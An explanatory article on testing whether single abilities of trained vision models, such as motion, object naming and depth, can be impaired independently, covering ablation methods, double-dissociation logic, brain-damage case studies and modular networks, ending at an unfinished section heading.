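# Whether single abilities of trained vision models, such as recognition, motion, depth and reading, can be impaired independently

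## What it means to damage one ability of a vision model

A vision model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on large numbers of images or videos rather than from rules written by a programmer. One trained model can often support several abilities, such as naming the object in a photograph, telling which way a ball is rolling, estimating how far away each surface is and, in some cases, reading printed words. An ability here means a task that a model performs above chance on a stated test. The usual training procedure does not require the network to keep these abilities separate, and the model's answers do not show whether it does.

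A direct way to test whether a vision model's abilities can be impaired independently is to disable part of the model and measure what it can still do. It might, for instance, lose the ability to detect motion but still name objects. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, came close to this result with a video encoder, a network that turns a clip into internal activity from which simpler programs can recover other information. They suppressed the exchange of information between neighbouring parts of the clip in a band of layers about a third of the way through the network. Before the damage, such a program recovered the direction of a moving ball with an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Afterwards, R² was 0.14. Accuracy at naming objects in still photographs fell only from 33.7%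 to 33.1%.

The question matters because developers may want to remove an unwanted ability from a model without breaking the rest of it. It is also relevant to whether researchers can understand a model's parts one at a time.

### From an image to layers of activity

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters, often three pixels by three, across the whole grid. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the numbers beneath them and adds the results. A filter that responds to vertical edges produces a map of where the vertical edges are. This map is called a channel, and each value in it is the output of one artificial neuron. Researchers call a channel or a single neuron a unit, and it is usually the smallest part they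 switch off. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so units deeper in the network respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer produces one score per category.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a vision network can work without sliding filters. Its vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a list of numbers (768 in the "Base" model), and the network adds numbers to this list that mark the patch's position. An extra list, the classification token, doesn't correspond to any patch and collects the information the network uses for its final answer.

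Every layer then does two things to these lists. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing *z* for the lists as they enter the layer:

*z′ = z + attention(z)*
*z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)*

Attention moves information between patches. For every patch, each attention head (Base has 12 per layer) computes a set of weights over all the patches, uses them to average a short summary of each, and adds the result to the receiving patch's list. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each patch separately, passing its list through 3,072 non-linear units and adding the result back. In a video encoder, the patches also extend over time, so the heads can move information between moments of a clip.

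The repeated "*z +*" means that each layer adds to a running sum instead of replacing the work of the layers before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. The paper is about language models, but vision transformers have the same structure. The heads in a layer work in parallel and each add a separate term to the sum, so a researcher can delete one head by leaving its term out. Base's 12 layers give the researcher 144 heads and 36,864 MLP units to choose from.

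The stream itself is harder to divide into parts. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate its axes, adjust the weights to match and get exactly the same behaviour, so no single number in the stream has a special role. The meaningful unit is the direction in which a layer writes. Suppose a stream holds only two numbers, *a* and *b*, and one head writes its message into their sum while another writes into their difference. Setting *a* to zero garbles both messages, but removing the "sum" direction erases the first and leaves the second intact. A set of such directions spans a subspace, which may involve every number in the stream.

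### Scoring recognition, motion and depth

Recognition is the simplest of the three to score. The usual test is top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model scores the correct category highest. A video encoder has no categories of its own, so researchers freeze the network and train a small classifier on its activity. The choice of classifier and layer can change the score greatly. *MV-JEPA* (2026) reports 76.74% for a released V-JEPA 2 encoder on all 50,000 validation images, using a classifier that learns which patches to weight. Joseph and colleagues studied V-JEPA 2 as one of two encoder families, and their starting point before damage was 33.7%. The object naming that survived their damage was therefore rather weak to begin with, and a more demanding test might have shown a larger loss.

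Motion is harder to measure. Many papers use collections of short clips and ask for the action: the type of dive in Diving48, the hand gesture in Jester, or the handling of everyday objects in Something-Something v2. A model may get some of these right from a single frame. Joseph and colleagues make this point about Something-Something v2, and prefer synthetic videos of a ball whose speed and direction they control exactly. Even that kind of test can sometimes be passed without detecting motion. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) compared V-JEPA with SigLIP, an encoder trained on still images and captions, and found that both allowed a simple classifier to identify motion direction almost perfectly, at 98.8% and 97.4%, because the object's starting position revealed its direction. V-JEPA did better than SigLIP on whether a clip ran forwards or backwards, at 80.8% to 65.3%.

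Shuffling a video's frames, or supplying only one, helps check whether a test depends on having several frames in order. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), the best classifier trained on V-JEPA's activity scored 95% on a benchmark of matched video pairs. The score fell to about 72% with shuffled frames and to about 11% with a single frame. The test therefore requires several frames, though much of it can be solved with them out of order.

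For depth, the model must predict a distance for every pixel. *Growing to See* (2026) describes a typical set-up on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes recorded with a depth sensor. The encoder stays frozen. For each pixel, a linear layer produces weights for 256 distances spaced evenly up to 10 metres, and the weighted average is the prediction. The score is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error over the picture's pixels. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large image encoder of that name, reports 0.309 metres on NYUv2 and 2.346 on KITTI, a set of street scenes with much longer distances. Other common scores are the average error as a fraction of the true distance (AbsRel) and the share of pixels whose prediction is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth (δ1). For a smaller DINOv3 model, *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) lists an AbsRel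 of 0.072 and a δ1 of 0.964.

Lower error is better, so damage to depth perception raises the error. No natural error value corresponds to being blind to depth, so the baseline for judging a loss is the error of a readout that ignores the picture and always predicts an average room. Such a readout would still be within a metre or two of the true depth in most places.

### Ablation, probes and dissociations

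Ablation means switching off part of a model and measuring what it can no longer do. A researcher might set one channel of a convolutional network to zero, run the ImageNet test again and find that accuracy has dropped from 76% to 75%, with most of the new mistakes among dog breeds.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests what information a layer contains without changing the model. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in that layer, with weights learned from examples, to decide, say, whether an object is moving left or right. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the layer in an easily accessible form, but the model may not use it. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare the methods of neuroscience and AI research, list this among the main criticisms of probes. They note that without an intervention, nobody knows whether the decoded information is necessary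 for the task, and the probe may have picked up something merely correlated with it.

A double dissociation requires two ablations, each of which impairs one ability and spares the other. For example, removing one set of heads might cut a model's motion score from 90% to 55% and leave naming at 80%, while removing a different set cuts naming to 30% and leaves motion at 90%. This is stronger evidence that the two abilities can be impaired independently than a single loss, which may only show that one task was more fragile.

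Modularity is the degree to which different abilities depend on different parts. A network of 100 units would be fully modular if 50 served only motion and the other 50 served only naming. If all 100 served both, it would not be modular, at least at the level of units. He and colleagues also treat modularity as a matter of degree. They call a function specialised if it consistently draws on only some of a system's components, and modular if that specialisation is very pronounced. The kind of part always needs stating. In the two-number stream above, for example, each message has its own direction, but each number carries a mix of the messages.

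That stream is a very small distributed representation, in which information is spread over many units and each unit also helps to represent something else. (Superposition is when a network represents more features than it has units.) Joseph and colleagues found a larger example in the direction of motion. Individual units had preferred directions that together covered the full circle, but a probe could still recover direction until the researchers had removed roughly 40 to 50 components. Pushing the activity along one of these components hardly changed the direction that a probe read out, leaving errors above 80 degrees from the intended angle, while pushing along all of them brought the error below half a degree. Ablating any one unit would do very little to an ability stored like this.

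### Patients who lost one part of vision

The logic of these tests comes from neurology, where researchers studied patients whose brains had been damaged by accidents or strokes. In 1980 a 43-year-old woman known as LM came to a Munich clinic about a year and a half after bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could no longer see things move. Zihl and Heywood (2015) report in *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* that people and cars were "suddenly here and then there", and that tea looked frozen as she poured it. She had no trouble with stationary objects or faces.

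Zihl, Von Cramon and Mai (1983), in *Selective disturbance of movement vision after bilateral brain damage*, showed how narrow LM's loss was. She had some motion vision in the centre of her visual field for targets moving no faster than 10 degrees of visual angle per second. In the periphery she could only tell a moving target from a stationary one. She had no visual impression of movement towards or away from her. She perceived movement normally by touch and hearing. Her colour and form vision, object recognition and judgement of distance were also intact. She later used her judgement of distance when pouring, learning to stop when the liquid was about a centimetre below the rim.

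Zihl and Heywood distinguish between showing that no other problem, such as poor eyesight or slow attention, explains a patient's loss of motion vision and showing that the patient lost nothing else. They argue that both were true of LM, and that no other patient's records are as thorough. Her loss probably came from damage to V5, also known as MT, a region whose cells respond to motion and mostly to its direction. Monkeys without this region have similar deficits. But *Area V5* notes that LM's damage extended considerably beyond V5, so her case cannot show that damage to V5 alone caused the loss.

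LM lost one ability and kept others. *Separate Processing of Texture and Form in the Ventral Stream* (Cavina-Pratesi, Kentridge and colleagues, 2009) describes two patients with opposite losses who were tested on the same task. DF had suffered carbon monoxide poisoning, and MS a suspected herpes infection of the brain. Each saw three objects in a column and had to say whether the top or the bottom one was the odd one out, by shape in some trials and by surface texture in others. Guessing gives 50%. DF scored 46% on shape and 66% on texture, while MS scored 72% on shape and 45% on texture. Brain scans showed the same pattern, in that the region that responds to shape in healthy people was active in MS but not in DF, and the region that responds to texture was active in DF but not in MS.

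The figures don't fit this pattern perfectly. Healthy volunteers scored only 62% on texture, so DF had little room to outperform MS, and the difference between the two patients on texture was no longer significant when they repeated the task inside the scanner. MS also scored below normal on shape, the spared ability, where the volunteers averaged 89%.

DF is better known for easily posting a card through a slot whose angle she could not report. In *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, Milner (2017) compares her with RV, a patient with damage further up, in the parietal lobes. RV could tell irregular objects apart but placed her fingers badly when picking them up, while DF did the opposite. Drawing on observations like those of DF, Goodale and Milner proposed in *Separate visual pathways for perception and action* (1992) that a ventral stream, running from the first visual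 area of the cortex along the underside of the brain to the temporal lobe, identifies objects. In their account, a dorsal stream, running up to the parietal lobe, guides the hand and eye towards them. This revised an earlier division, which *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* traces to Ungerleider and Mishkin in 1982, between a pathway for what an object is and one for where it is.

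Milner states explicitly that neither stream works alone. When DF reached for an object only two seconds after seeing it, DF's grip no longer fitted the object's size, presumably because a delayed grasp relies on a stored image from the ventral stream. Researchers have also kept subdividing the scheme. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes at least three dorsal pathways, up to six ventral systems and a proposed third stream for social perception.

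Motion vision needs the ventral side of the brain as well as the dorsal side, where textbooks usually place it. In *The role of human ventral visual cortex in motion perception*, Gilaie-Dotan, Saygin and colleagues (2013) studied five patients with ventral damage, all of whom had trouble recognising objects or reading. In one task, some dots drift together while the rest move at random, and the score is the share of dots that must drift together for the viewer to notice the drift. Two patients with right-sided damage needed 54% and 71%, against about 17% for matched controls. Two with left-sided damage did as well as their controls. The patient who needed 71% had a small lesion that left V5 untouched, and V5 responded normally in brain scans.

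The result comes from only five patients, and one of the two with high thresholds had scattered damage elsewhere. MS also fits it imperfectly, since he can still perceive motion despite extensive ventral damage on both sides, although he took different tests. The result is still a reason for caution in work on models, because a researcher who removed the units that respond most to objects and then tested only object naming would not notice a loss of motion perception.

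## What a selective deficit proves, and how to test for one

A selective deficit is a loss in one ability that is clearly larger than both the loss in other abilities and the loss from removing the same number of parts at random. For a developer who wants a model to stop reading text but keep doing everything else, such a deficit is enough. Concluding that the impaired ability and the others depend on different parts of the model requires a further inference, which neuropsychologists have debated for decades.

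### How one shared resource produces a single dissociation

Suppose abilities A and B draw on the same pool of units, and let *r* be the fraction of the pool that still works. Accuracy on A equals *r*. B is easier, so its accuracy is the smaller of 1 and 2*r*. The undamaged model scores 100% on both. Ablating half of the pool cuts A to 50% and leaves B at 100%. Every unit in the pool serves both abilities, but the result looks like the loss of a part dedicated to A. Only heavier damage shows that B needs the pool too. When *r* is 0.25, A scores 25% and B scores 50%.

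The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called this a resource artefact. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) repeats his example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this deficit doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for them. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares a resource artefact to a damaged knee that stops someone running but not walking.

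The video encoder that lost the direction of a moving ball but could still name objects showed a single dissociation. Here again, then, reading out direction may just have needed more of whatever the ablation removed than naming objects did.

### What a crossed pattern rules out

Suppose two ablations leave amounts *r*₁ and *r*₂ of the shared resource, with *r*₁ larger. If neither ability ever gets worse as the resource grows, both A and B must be at least as good after the first ablation as after the second. So if A is better after the first but B is better after the second, no single resource of this kind can explain the result, whatever the shapes of the two curves.

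A test for a double dissociation must compare the two ablated models with each other on each ability. Davies credits Shallice with showing that comparing the two abilities within each damaged system is not enough. Suppose abilities A and B depend on the same resource, and *r* is the fraction of it left after ablation. B's accuracy equals *r*, while A's stays at 100% until *r* falls to 0.5 and then drops linearly to zero at *r* = 0.3. A model with *r* = 0.6 scores 100% on A and 60% on B, and a model with *r* = 0.35 scores 25% on A and 35% on B. The first model is better at A and the second is better at B, which resembles a double dissociation, but the second model is worse than the first at both tasks because it has lost more of the resource. The patients DF and MS pass the stricter test, since MS outscored DF on shape and DF outscored MS on texture.

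The argument also assumes that both abilities benefit from the resource. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, objected that a single process can produce a double dissociation as well as a single one. They added that the usual reasoning assumes damage or an experimental change affects one process at a time, which most psychologists no longer believed. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, work out when the objection applies. A crossed pattern on its own refutes a single process only if both tasks improve, or both decline, as the process gets stronger. Suppose a video model averages neighbouring frames. More averaging reduces noise, which helps the model name objects, but it also blurs movement. One ablation that increased the averaging and another that reduced it would together produce a crossed pattern, even though both changed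 the same process.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stronger test, called reversed association. It requires one pair of conditions in which the two abilities rise or fall together, and another pair in which one rises while the other falls. A single process cannot produce both, provided that each ability moves in only one direction as the process strengthens. In a vision model, removing a few random units and then many easily produces the first pair. Even so, the test shows only that at least two processes affect the scores, and one of them could be the overall condition of the network.

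Kadlec and van Rooij show, contrary to Dunn and Kirsner's original claim, that the two processes need not even be independent of each other. Suppose one process has strength *p* and the other has strength −*p*², so the first wholly determines the second. If A depends on their sum, *p* − *p*², and B depends on *p* alone, then raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 improves both abilities, with A going from 0.16 to 0.25. Raising *p* further to 0.8 improves B again but returns A to 0.16. This is a reversed association, even though *p* alone determines both abilities.

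### A double dissociation without dedicated parts

Even a fully crossed pattern of deficits does not require a separate part for each ability. The best-known demonstration is Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), which reproduces a contrast between two patients in a small network that pronounces written words by way of their meaning. PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones.

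Bullinaria (2005) describes the design in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. The network has 32 units for letters in particular positions, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds. Ten hidden units connect letters to meaning, and another ten connect meaning to sound. Ten "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units and pull a roughly correct set of features towards the nearest meaning the network has learned. The vocabulary is 40 words, half concrete and half abstract, and the concrete words have more features of meaning.

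Whether the network read concrete or abstract words better depended on where it was damaged. After a random 20% of the connections leaving the letter units were cut, it still read 53% of concrete words but only 25% of abstract ones. After 70% of the connections into the clean-up units were cut, it read 28% of concrete words and 43% of abstract ones. These averages over many random cuts pass the stricter check because the advantage switched from concrete to abstract words.

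Every word uses both the direct route and the clean-up units, but in different proportions. Concrete words have many features, which drive the clean-up units strongly, so these units often repair a faulty signal from the letters. Abstract words get less of this help and depend more on the direct route. The model read abstract words better than concrete ones only after severe damage to the clean-up units. Moderate damage there made no consistent difference.

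Plaut also warned against relying on single patients, because lesions of equal size in the same network varied in their effects. According to Malharin and colleagues, random cuts to either route could produce either deficit, although each route usually produced its typical one. They then tried a simpler network, with 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which also connected to one another. They trained ten versions and damaged ten copies of each. Cutting connections from letters to meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but in some of the 100 damaged networks it hurt concrete words more. Cutting connections among the meaning units disproportionately hurt only concrete words. The first result sets a low bar for a double dissociation, since they counted any network in which concrete words were hurt even slightly more, and random cuts will produce some of these by chance.

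Bullinaria thinks Plaut's result is less of an exception than the paper's title suggests. The two routes contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, and the remaining disagreement is over whether to call the routes modules. In earlier work, Bullinaria and Nick Chater had damaged networks in which every hidden unit took part in everything. Random damage to large networks produced only single dissociations, because the items that a network learned first and best also survived longest. Very small networks produced apparent double dissociations, because one unit in a small network can matter so much that it acts as a module by itself, but these dissociations disappeared in larger networks.

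Bullinaria later found an exception to this rule too. A network with 100 hidden units learned 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, which appeared about 30 times as often. This higher frequency protected the irregular items about as well as regularity protected the others. Bullinaria then obtained a crossed pattern by comparing the removal of units with the removal of connections, at carefully chosen amounts of damage. Because this required such a careful balance, it probably doesn't explain most results, but two visual tests can easily differ in both the frequency and the regularity of what they require.

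### How much separation a double dissociation needs

A double dissociation also reveals little about how much two abilities share. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines two tasks that use the same machinery except for one tiny component each. Similarly, one person can be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, though both foods pass through the same digestive system. In a vision model, the tiny components might be the final weights that turn shared activity into an object's name or a direction of motion. Deleting each set separately would produce a perfect double dissociation between abilities that share every earlier layer.

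Shallice, whom Davies quotes, gave the example of one patient who might see perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another who might have the opposite loss. The cells for these two positions do the same job in different places, so it makes little sense to call them separate systems. Similarly, a researcher could blind a vision transformer to the left or right half of its images by deleting patches.

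Shallice and Davies nevertheless defend inferring separate parts from a double dissociation when separate parts explain it better than the alternatives do. The inference is not a deduction, and further evidence may overturn it. Davies gives a successful example from the 1960s, when most psychologists thought that memories reached long-term storage through short-term memory. The patient HM fitted that view, since he had kept his short-term memory but could not store new events. KF had the opposite problem. He could barely repeat two digits yet learned new material normally. The accepted model ruled this out, so psychologists had to allow for a second route into long-term memory.

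Artificial networks suit this kind of inference better than patients do in some respects. According to Davies, researchers who study patients assume that everyone's mind had the same basic structure before the injury, and that damage removes components without adding new ones. In a model, a researcher can run both ablations on identical copies and keep the remaining weights fixed. The researcher can also repeat an ablation hundreds of times, which answers Plaut's worry about single cases.

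### Damage that spreads beyond the removed part

Another assumption, which is harder to defend, is that damage has only local effects, so the undamaged components go on working as before. Farah (1994) explained in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* that people generally assume this when they infer the mind's structure from selective losses. Farah called it the locality assumption and criticised it.

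The locality assumption, that damage to one part of a system leaves the other parts working as before, can fail in a network whose parts constantly support one another. For example, a network might store how things look in one group of units and what they are for in another, with most of its knowledge about living things being visual. Damage to the visual group alone can then also impair functional knowledge about animals, because the functional units have lost the support they relied on. Someone who assumed that damage has only local effects might wrongly infer that the network has a separate store for living things. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a reply to Farah, argues that one can give up the assumption without accepting that representations are distributed.

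Ablating part of a vision transformer leaves the other weights unchanged but alters the signals passing through them. The model repeatedly rescales each patch's list of numbers, roughly by dividing it by its overall size. Suppose one head writes a message of strength 3 and another writes one of strength 4 in a perpendicular direction. Their combined size is 5 (because 3² + 4² = 5²), so after rescaling the first message has strength 0.6. Deleting the second head raises that to 1, even though the first head is unchanged. If the model gets worse at naming objects after such an ablation, this change in scale could be the cause, even if the deleted head carried no information about objects.

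### Removing parts of a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the logic of ablation on a device that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers, running the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others kept all three games from starting. A much smaller number were each necessary for only one game.

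These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, which one game happened to need in a way that the others did not. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that they are Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. They expect that ablation would have been more informative if the chip had performed a single operation over and over.

A chip is more brittle than a large trained network, which usually tolerates the loss of one unit. But deficits in a network are still hard to interpret, because many visual benchmarks, like the games, involve several operations at once. If removing a set of units lowers the score on Something-Something v2, those units may help recognize hands and objects rather than motion. The synthetic clips of a ball come closer to testing a single operation.

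### Choosing which parts to remove

To test for a selective deficit, researchers first choose whether to remove units, attention heads or directions in the model's activity. If they find no selective deficit, that result applies only to the kind of part they removed. For example, removing units can miss an ability stored along a direction that spans many units.

One way to choose parts is with a localizer, a contrast between two sets of stimuli that neuroscientists use to find brain regions. For motion, the two sets might be moving clips and still ones, and for reading, pictures of words and pictures of other things. The researcher records every unit's response to both sets and calculates a *t*-statistic:

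*t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)*

*m* is the unit's average response to a set, *s* is the standard deviation of its responses and *n* is the number of stimuli. Suppose a unit averages 2.0 over 200 moving clips and 1.4 over 200 still ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both sets. The denominator is 0.1, so *t* is 6. If the standard deviation were 5, *t* would be only 1.2, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

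The researcher then ranks the units by *t* and removes, say, the top 1%, which is 369 of the 36,864 MLP units in a Base-sized vision transformer. A 5% significance threshold alone would be too lax, because about 1,800 of these units would pass it even if none distinguished the two sets.

A localizer finds units that respond to something, but the model may not use them. Ranking units by importance tests this more directly. The simplest method is to ablate each unit separately and record how much the score falls. When there are too many units for that, the effect can be approximated. If a unit's output is *a* and the model's error is *L*, setting the unit to zero changes the error by about −*a* × ∂*L*/∂*a*, and a single backward pass gives this estimate for every unit. The most important units for motion may be important for everything, so a search for a selective deficit has to rank units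 by their importance for motion minus their importance for the ability that should survive.

### What to put in place of the removed part

When part of a model is removed, something must replace its output, and the choice of replacement can change the result. The simplest replacement is zero. Suppose a unit's output always lies between 4 and 6, and the next unit subtracts 5 and responds to the difference, which normally lies between −1 and 1. Setting the first unit's output to zero makes the difference −5, a value the second unit never received in training. The model may then fail because of this unfamiliar input, even if the first unit carried no useful information.

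Replacing the output with its average over many images, here 5, avoids this. The next unit receives an ordinary value that no longer depends on the image. Averages can still combine into patterns that no real image would produce, so some researchers use resampling, which gives the part the value it had for another, randomly chosen image. Resampled values are realistic, but they may carry wrong information. If the model is shown a ball rolling left but receives values from a clip of a ball rolling right, it may confidently give the wrong answer, and accuracy can fall below chance.

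The choice between zeros and average weights does not always matter. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed 25% to 100% of the weights in selected parts of language models with about a billion parameters, and got qualitatively similar results when they used average weights instead. They still treat their ablations as stress tests, not as evidence of what each part normally does, because damage puts a model in states unlike those in its training.

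In other networks, the method of damage has determined which ability suffered. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) compared ways of damaging two older networks, including cutting connections, removing units, shrinking all weights and adding noise. In a network that named animals and artefacts, adding noise to the weights harmed animal naming more than artefact naming, as an earlier study had found, while cutting connections harmed both. When the network was trained on a different set of items, cutting connections harmed artefact naming more. The difference came from statistical properties of the training items, such as how many features each category had. In the second network, which performed sequences of everyday actions, all the methods except shrinking the weights had equivalent effects. A deficit that appears under both zero and mean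 replacement is therefore better evidence than one that appears under only one of them.

### Control ablations and matched tests

A control ablation removes the same number of units, chosen at random from the same layers. Matching the number accounts for the general damage of losing units. Matching the layers accounts for their position, since an early layer feeds everything after it and removing 50 units there may do far more damage than removing 50 near the output. A stricter control also matches how active the units are, because a localizer tends to pick strongly responding units, whose removal would disturb the model whatever their function.

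One random set is not enough for comparison, because removing some sets does more harm than removing others. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) compared each group of units they tested in image classifiers with 19 random groups. They formed the real groups by clustering units that had strong connections or correlated activity. If a real group is no different from the random ones, there is a one in 20 chance that removing it does the most harm. Removing a real group did unusual amounts of harm more often than chance would predict, but the average harm was not always greater than that from removing random groups.

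The two ability tests need matching as well. In the shared-pool example, B survived because it had more capacity than it needed for 100% accuracy, so the first half of the damage did not lower its score. The simplest precaution is to adjust both tests, for example by adding noise to the images, until the undamaged model scores about the same on each, well below 100% and well above chance. If the chance levels differ, the researcher can express each score as a fraction of the distance between chance and the undamaged score. A fall from 90% to 70% removes half of the model's above-chance accuracy on a two-way choice, where chance is 50%, but less than a quarter on a test with 1,000 categories.

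Testing several strengths of damage is better than testing one. Suppose the motion score is plotted against the naming score for random ablations of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the units. If the points fall on one curve, that curve shows how general damage affects the two scores in this model, and a selective ablation should fall well away from it.

The statistical test should compare the two losses directly. A significant fall in motion and a non-significant fall in naming do not establish a selective deficit, because one loss may lie just past the threshold and the other just short of it. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005) reported that the conventional criteria very often found a dissociation in simulated patients who were equally impaired on both tasks, while criteria that John Crawford and Paul Garthwaite had developed kept such errors to an acceptable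 level. According to Davies, Crawford and colleagues had already proposed that a dissociation should require a significant difference between a patient's two scores.

### Readouts, held-out data and redundancy

After an ablation, a researcher can keep the encoder's original readout fixed or train a new one. Suppose two units both carry the direction of motion and the original readout uses only the first. Ablating the first unit reduces the original readout's accuracy to chance, but a new readout learns to use the second unit and restores full accuracy. The original readout's failure shows that its answers depended on the ablated unit, not that the encoder lost the information about motion. A researcher can claim that the information was lost only if the deficit remains after training a new readout.

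Retraining is also risky, because the new readout may pass the test in a different way, such as by using the ball's starting position. Chater describes the same problem with people. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write with it, although both tasks normally use the right. The injury affects the two tasks differently because the left hand can replace the right in only one of them.

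The images used to choose which parts of the model to remove must also differ from those used to measure the damage. Among thousands of units, some will appear important for a particular set of images by chance, and removing them will lower the score on those images more than on new ones. Choosing how many units to remove, and from which layer, requires separate data for the same reason. A researcher who tries 12 layers and reports the most selective one should confirm the result on clips that were not used to choose it.

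Redundancy can hide a part's role. If either of two heads is enough to detect motion, removing one has no effect, and an importance ranking based on single removals places both at the bottom. Removing both shows that the model depends on them. Roll and colleagues encountered this problem in a language model with 7 billion parameters, where ablating a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. But removing 25% of the weights in one component of the feed-forward blocks (the language-model counterpart of the MLP) across several layers at once made the model fall into repetitive loops in 41% of responses, compared with 2% for a component of attention. Finding that no single part matters is therefore weak evidence that an ability is spread evenly across the model. One remedy is to ablate random combinations of heads and estimate each head's contribution from the results.

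### A worked example

Suppose a researcher uses a localizer to choose 369 units that respond more to moving clips than to still ones. The researcher tests motion and naming on new clips and images, and retrains both readouts after each ablation. The figures for random ablations are averages over 19 random sets of units matched for layer. All the numbers are invented.

| Model and units removed | Motion accuracy | Naming accuracy | Motion loss | Naming loss | Motion loss minus naming loss |
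|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, none | 84% | 82% | – | – | – |
| First model, 369 chosen | 51% | 78% | 33 | 4 | 29 |
| First model, 369 random | 79% | 77% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Second model, none | 84% | 82% | – | – | – |
| Second model, 369 chosen | 54% | 78% | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Second model, 369 random | 60% | 79% | 24 | 3 | 21 |

Motion is the target ability and naming is the control. In the first model, the loss in motion minus the loss in naming is 29 points for the chosen units and 0 for the random ones, so the choice of units accounts for all 29 points of selectivity. If the differences for the 19 random sets ranged from −3 to 4 points, the chosen set is far outside that range.

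Ablating the chosen units has almost the same effect in the second model, where motion falls 26 points more than naming. But ablating random units produces a difference of 21 points, so the choice of units accounts for only 5. Motion in this model is fragile, and almost any damage of that size would impair it first.

The first model still shows only a single dissociation. The researcher could next remove 369 units chosen for their importance to naming. If this left motion at 80% and cut naming to 45%, motion would be better after the naming ablation (80%) than after the motion ablation (51%), and naming would be better after the motion ablation (78%) than after the naming ablation (45%). A single resource that both abilities benefit from could not produce this crossed pattern, which a researcher can summarize with a double dissociation index. Both sets of units might still contribute to both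 abilities in different degrees, as the two routes did in Plaut's network. The 4-point loss in each spared ability would be consistent with that.

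## Networks trained from scratch on two visual tasks

A researcher who trains a network from scratch can choose its tasks, images and connections, then look for units that serve only one task. Researchers have less control over finished models. For example, if two networks are trained on the same images but different pairs of tasks, a difference in how their units are divided between tasks probably comes from the choice of tasks.

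### Naming a shape and finding its position

Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are "What" and "Where" Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, tried to explain why the brain uses separate pathways to identify objects and to locate them. They trained a network on 81 images, each a five-by-five grid of cells that were either on or off. Each image contained one of nine three-by-three shapes in one of nine positions. Nine of the network's output units indicated the shape, and another nine indicated the position.

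A layer of hidden units sat between the image and the outputs. In some networks, every hidden unit connected to all 18 outputs. In split networks, some hidden units connected only to the shape outputs and the rest only to the position outputs. O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990) explain in *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties* that a split network learned the two tasks much more efficiently than an undivided one, but only if the hidden units were divided in the right proportion.

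The shape task should get more of the hidden units than the position task, because it is harder. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, point out that a weighted sum of the 25 cells is enough to find the position, so the position task needs no hidden units.

Rueckl and colleagues divided the network themselves, so their result shows that separation can be useful but not that training produces it. Jacobs, Jordan and Andrew Barto (1991) therefore built a network in which training determined which part learned which task. Jacobs and Jordan describe a later version with three "expert" networks, which have 36, 18 and no hidden units. Each expert receives the image and a signal indicating whether to report shape or position. A "gating" network receives only the signal and sets each expert's share, *g*, of the final answer.

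After each image, the training rule corrects every expert in proportion to a number *c*. In a simplified form, where *e* is an expert's squared error, the number for expert 1 is:

*c₁ = g₁exp(−e₁/2) / [g₁exp(−e₁/2) + g₂exp(−e₂/2) + g₃exp(−e₃/2)]*

If the three shares are equal and the errors are 1, 3 and 3, the best expert gets 58% of the correction and the others get 21% each. The rule also moves the shares towards these percentages, so a small early lead on one task tends to grow. In the simulations, the expert without hidden units always learned position and one of the larger experts learned shape.

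Deleting one of these experts after training should therefore remove one ability and spare the other. But the design strongly favours this outcome, since the gating network receives the name of the current task and the training rule concentrates learning in one expert at a time. Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, argues that such a system is difficult to set up without a bias towards modularity.

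### When sharing hidden units works better

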